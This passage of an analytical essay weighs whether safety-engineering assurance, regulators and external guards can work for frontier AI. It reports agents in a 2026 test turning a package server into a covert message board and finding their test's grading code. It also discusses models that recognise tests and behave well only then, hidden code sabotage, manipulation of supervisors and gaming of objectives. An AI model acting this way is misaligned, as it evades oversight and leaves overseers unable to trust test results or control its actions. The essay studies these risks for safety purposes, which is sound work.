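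Companies can reduce the legal risk by asking the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, and by sharing safety information without discussing prices or release dates. A government can avoid much of the problem by setting the release conditions itself, so that companies do not have to agree on them.

### When Boeing's employees worked for the FAA

Giving the job to a regulator risks capture. The FAA has never had enough specialists to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, and they dealt with the agency directly. From 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers.

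By the time of the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people was overseeing some 1,500 Boeing employees in this programme. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. The House committee that investigated the crashes found cases in which Boeing's authorised employees knew of a problem and did not tell the FAA. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each of these employees and prohibited managers from interfering with their work.

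AI regulators will be tempted to delegate for the same reason. Developers have most of the people who understand frontier models, as well as the computers needed to test them. Officials could still let a company run the tests if they chose some of them, watched the testing and repeated a sample. The employees who ran the tests would need a direct line to the regulator and protection from dismissal.

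Companies can also influence the rules before a regulator applies them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost some of its safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied. Experts also move between the companies and government. By the time Singer and colleagues published their advice on carrying out the law, one contributor had joined Anthropic, an adviser had joined OpenAI, and another contributor had joined the California office that receives the incident reports. Singer and colleagues disclosed these moves, which are not evidence of bias. But a state that wants inspectors who understand frontier models will often have to hire people who have worked for the companies or soon will.

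## Alignment researchers' doubts about applying these methods to capable AI

Some alignment researchers doubt that safety engineers' methods will work on highly capable AI systems. If the methods don't work, an audit showing that an AI company has followed them is worth little. Austin Long, a doctoral student among the University of York's safety assurance researchers, makes this argument in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026). Feakins and colleagues belong to the same research community.

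Long argues that applying standard assurance to a highly capable AI system immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. These are the problems of agent foundations, the theoretical study of what an agent is, what it means for an agent to have goals, and how an agent can reason about a world it is part of.

### Engineers or scientists

Long observes that people who worry about advanced AI and people who expect humanity to muddle through increasingly disagree about whether AI safety is a job for engineers or scientists. Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, took the engineers' side on Twitter in 2021, calling the rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes a group of very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he called for hundreds of pages of documentation on how AI should behave in each application and how much error is acceptable.

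The essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is a reply to Achiam. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. From 2015 to 2021, the essay's author worked as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe.

Those engineers knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions, and they had models that predicted its performance from the properties of its parts. They designed their tests to produce measurements they could compare with the predictions, so even when a device survived a vibration test, the measurements could show that they had misunderstood something. The solar probe package worked the first time, although nobody could test it in the sun's atmosphere beforehand.

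The essay argues that nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company. In 1994, for example, nobody could have told Jeff Bezos how to run a modern cloud computing business, because none existed. An AI that could do what Bezos did would be valuable because it could do things nobody had specified.

One reader replied that engineers could still make models reliable at narrower tasks, such as resisting a certain kind of attack 99.99 per cent of the time. The author compared this to testing a car at low speed on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain, since a system can be reliable in familiar conditions without being robust to new ones.

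The two sides disagree less than it seems. According to the essay, rigorous engineering is the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time, but nobody yet understands AI well enough to do it. Achiam wanted developers to start writing specifications anyway. There is some historical support for both positions. Engineers fitted safety valves to boilers long before physicists worked out thermodynamics, but they also learned from many explosions.

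Some researchers are trying to develop the missing science. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), a new organisation called Sequent wants to find principled reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well on long real-world tasks. It considers most of the leading companies' alignment work "essentially reactive" and hopes to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million.

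Theoretical proposals can also leave out parts of safety engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby examined a proposal for "guaranteed safe" AI, which would use mathematics to prove that a system meets a safety specification. They found that it covered describing the environment, writing the safety requirements and verifying the system, but did not explicitly cover hazard analysis or checking that the requirements were the right ones. Without those steps, researchers could prove that a system meets a specification that omits an important hazard.

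### Where the system ends

Assurance begins with a system boundary, which separates the system from its environment. Long explains that designers usually put the parts they control inside it. If they draw the boundary too narrowly, they overlook risks they are responsible for, but if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for risks they cannot control.

OpenAI meant each run in its July 2026 test to be independent, but agents in different runs turned an internal package manager, a server that supplies software to other computers, into a message board and shared what they had learned. This made it unclear what counted as the agent. Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, asks whether it was the trained model, one running copy of it, a copy with its memory and tools, or the whole group. The answer affects the remedy, because retraining the model makes sense if each copy was the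 problem, but closing the message board might do more if the problem was the group.

Theorists have studied the more general question of where an agent ends and its environment begins. *embedded agency as a lens on llm systems* contrasts real agents with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that receives information and acts through clear channels. An embedded agent is part of its environment, has no such channels, and can reason about and improve itself. If an AI agent can edit its own instructions or start new copies of itself, it can change the system after engineers have drawn the system's boundary. Nobody has a general theory of where to draw the boundary around such an agent.

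In July, engineers could have managed without that theory by drawing the boundary around every computer the agents could reach and asking what the agents could do with each one. The package manager would have been on the list. A harder case is an agent that can create connections nobody listed, for example by writing new software or hiring a person. Engineers can block these actions, but blocking them makes the agent less useful.

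### Operating conditions and intended use

Engineers argue for a system's safety only within its operating domain. Long notes that they also usually focus on harm from its intended use rather than from attacks. Both limits are harder to apply to capable AI.

A company can restrict a coding agent to certain programs and tools, much as a regulator might approve a runway detector for certain airports. But an AI that ran a company for years would face conditions that nobody could list in advance, including some it had created. Its developers would need to know what makes good behaviour carry over from tested conditions to untested ones. Aircraft engineers can use the physics of flight to predict how a wing will behave at a new speed, but AI developers have no comparable theory of a model's motives.

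The high-reliability essay likens expanding the operating domain gradually, and learning along the way, to testing whether a nuclear bomb will ignite the atmosphere by first exploding one with a tenth of the power. The comparison fits dangers that appear suddenly, such as a system becoming able to disable its overseers, better than problems such as faulty code, where developers get warning from small failures before large ones occur.

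Safety engineers address deliberate attacks through an approach called security-informed safety. Robin Bloomfield and colleagues have argued since 2013 that a system cannot be safe if it is not secure, so safety analysis has to consider attacks as well as accidents. An analyst asks how somebody would defeat each safeguard. Research on AI control already does this, treating the model itself as the possible attacker.

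Security-informed safety requires an assumption about what the attacker can do. Guards at a nuclear plant, for example, prepare for a certain number of intruders with certain weapons. A developer can make a similar assumption about a model whose abilities it has measured well. But OpenAI underestimated its model in July, and the assumption will be harder to justify if models become better than their testers at finding weaknesses. The method is still the right way to look for attacks, but it does not justify confidence that a much more capable model has no attacks that the developer missed.

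### Harm and the worst reading of an instruction

Safety engineers can usually recognise the harms they are trying to prevent, such as injury or damage to property. Some harms that a capable AI agent could cause are harder to define. For example, an agent might persuade its supervisors to approve something they would otherwise have rejected, and nobody has a precise test that separates manipulation from good advice. Researchers also don't know how to state a goal so that the results remain acceptable however hard a system pursues it.

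Engineers can reduce this problem by considering the worst reading of each instruction. If a company tells an agent to reduce security alerts, the agent could switch off the alarm instead of repairing the faults. An engineer who notices this will require the alarm to stay on. Another reader of the high-reliability essay recommended Nancy Leveson's methods because they start from the outcomes to avoid, so nobody has to specify everything the system should do. For instance, if lightning would destroy a device, engineers using these methods make sure it is never outside during a thunderstorm.

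*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* argues that lengthening a list of prohibitions would not make an AI safer. An AI that follows only the letter of the list will find loopholes however long it is, and for an AI that follows the spirit, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages.

The point about loopholes is strong, because the engineers can rule out only the bad readings they think of. The argument against long specifications is weaker. Testers can also use a specification to decide what to look for, and outsiders can use it to object to the company's choices. "Don't do bad things" would not serve either purpose. As another reader pointed out, developers already write long specifications for chatbots, covering subjects such as medical advice and biological weapons.

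### Tests that a model can recognise

The most serious objection is that test results may be unreliable evidence about an AI model, which, unlike a refinery valve, might behave differently because somebody is testing it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes agents that might behave harmlessly whenever they recognise a test. An agent could also behave well until a particular date after its release, or misbehave only when its supervisors were not paying attention.

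People have programmed machines to behave differently during tests. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving. Volkswagen's engineers had written the rule, so investigators could look for it in the code. An AI model might learn such a rule in training, and then there would be no line of code to find.

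Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could already tell records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. The July 2026 incident suggests that recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. According to Autio, some of OpenAI's agents found the public paper and code for the test they were taking and formed a mistaken theory of how it was graded. A test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use.

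A simple calculation shows how much evidence a developer could lose. By the formula for failure-free testing, 300 tests without misbehaviour support a claim that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 1 per cent of similar tasks. Suppose that the model recognises some of the tests, always behaves well in those, and never mistakes a real task for a test:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that provide useful evidence | Highest rate of misbehaviour consistent with the results (95 per cent confidence) |
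|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | About 1 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 30 | About 10 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 3 | About 63 per cent |

The developer would not know which row applied, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. More tests of the same kind would help only if the model mistook some of them for real tasks.

Developers can make tests more realistic and watch for misbehaviour in ordinary use, as the researchers who measured Volkswagen's emissions on the road did. But some misbehaviour could do irreversible harm before anyone noticed it. Anthropic has described an approach in which developers would run many different alignment audits in parallel during training, some examining the model's internal workings and others prompting it outside its usual role as an assistant. A model that recognised one kind of audit might not recognise another. However, if developers kept retraining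 the model until it passed every audit, they might only hide the problem, as the refinery engineer warned.

In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer can record "the model may have recognised the tests" as a defeater. This stops the developer from quietly ignoring the problem but does not provide the missing evidence. Test recognition is therefore a problem for the method itself when a safety case uses good behaviour in tests as evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It is much less of a problem when the case relies on guards, especially if human testers have attacked them directly.

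### Guards that do not depend on understanding the model

Guards can keep a system within what Bloomfield and Rushby call a "viability domain", a region of operation where it remains safe. The two compare this to monitoring an animal's health by its temperature, breathing and heart rate.

Brooker (2026) recommends putting a "deterministic, strong, box" around an AI agent. The box enforces its policy outside the model, so nothing in the agent's instructions or memory can override it. For example, a company could let a customer service agent issue refunds of up to $200. A customer might persuade the model to approve a $5,000 refund, but the software that checks the amount would still block it. This protection does not depend on the model's motives or on whether it recognises that it is being tested.

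The box enforces only the rules its designers wrote. A customer could persuade the agent to issue 25 refunds of $200, so the company also needs a limit on the total. OpenAI's agents similarly had permission to reach a server but used it for a purpose its designers had not intended. Engineers can fix such gaps once they notice them, and a guard based on simple quantities is much easier to examine than the model.

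Guards are less useful when recognizing a danger requires understanding what the AI has produced. A program can check the size of a refund, but it can't reliably tell whether 10,000 lines of new code contain subtle sabotage. A company will probably use another AI model for that, and if the two models are similar, both may fail for the same reason. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly criticize companies that respond to problems mainly by adjusting the model itself, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

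One reader of the high-reliability essay, who had a background in distributed computing, was more optimistic. They suggested that a data centre full of AI systems could be made reliable even if 0.1 per cent of them were misaligned, or all of them were misaligned 0.1 per cent of the time, because engineers know how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts.

Suppose a company lets three copies of a model vote on every important action. If each copy independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being misaligned, at least two will be misaligned only about 3 times in a million. If the same situations cause every copy to misbehave, all three will vote the wrong way 1 time in 1,000, so voting achieves nothing. Copies of one model are more likely to fail together than independently. Redundancy can still help, but a developer has to show that the copies fail separately before claiming the lower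 failure rate.

### Greenblatt's objection to arguing for safety

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote on the organization's blog that writing a safety case would probably have "bad epistemic effects on researchers" because they would be arguing that a model is safe. He would rather they focus on gathering evidence about the risk.

Leveson's warning about confirmation bias was much the same, and the Nimrod safety case shows that the danger is real.

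Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to gather evidence about risk throughout development. They think Greenblatt's criticism applies to safety cases that merely confirm a decision, which they also oppose. Their description of good practice is fair, but developers under pressure to release a model may not follow it.

A reader of Greenblatt's post doubted that renaming safety cases "risk reports" would make researchers more willing to discuss extreme dangers. The name alone probably wouldn't, but someone writing a risk report can put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent or 20 per cent, whereas someone writing a safety case knows from the start what they are supposed to conclude. Developers could combine the two by having one team write the safety case and another estimate the risk without seeing it. OpenAI does part of this with its dissent reports, though the dissenters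 see the argument first.

Greenblatt's objection therefore applies mainly when the people who want to release a model write the only assessment of it. Hazard analysis, guards and recorded doubts do not require anyone to argue that the model is safe.

### When nobody can make a convincing case

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Alek Westover (2026) criticises a proposal to use safety cases to control the speed of AI development. Under this proposal, a company would have to convince outside auditors that a model was safe to deploy, and stop development if it could not. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on confusing and controversial judgements, while companies would press them to approve the model.

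If nobody can make a convincing safety case, auditors who apply the method honestly should refuse permission. Westover predicts that auditors will instead give in, and that companies will continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This objection is about auditors' conduct, not the logic of safety cases. The FAA's oversight of the 737 MAX gives some reason to take the prediction seriously.

Westover's other main objection is that even if auditors could judge every deployment perfectly, somebody could steal a dangerous model, or the methods for making it, before its developer tried to deploy it. The rule could also discourage companies from running models on tasks where they might misbehave, including cyberattack tests, so the public might know less about what the models can do. A safety case for training could cover theft of the model, but a case about one model is a poor way to decide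 how fast the whole industry should move.

As a stopgap, Westover prefers legal limits that do not depend on judging whether each model is safe, such as barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research. Such a limit is easier to enforce because an inspector can check a model's age. It is also cruder, because it would delay harmless models and allow dangerous ones after six months. Westover wants some of the extra time to be spent developing a better science of risk assessment, which auditors would need to judge whether a safety case is convincing.
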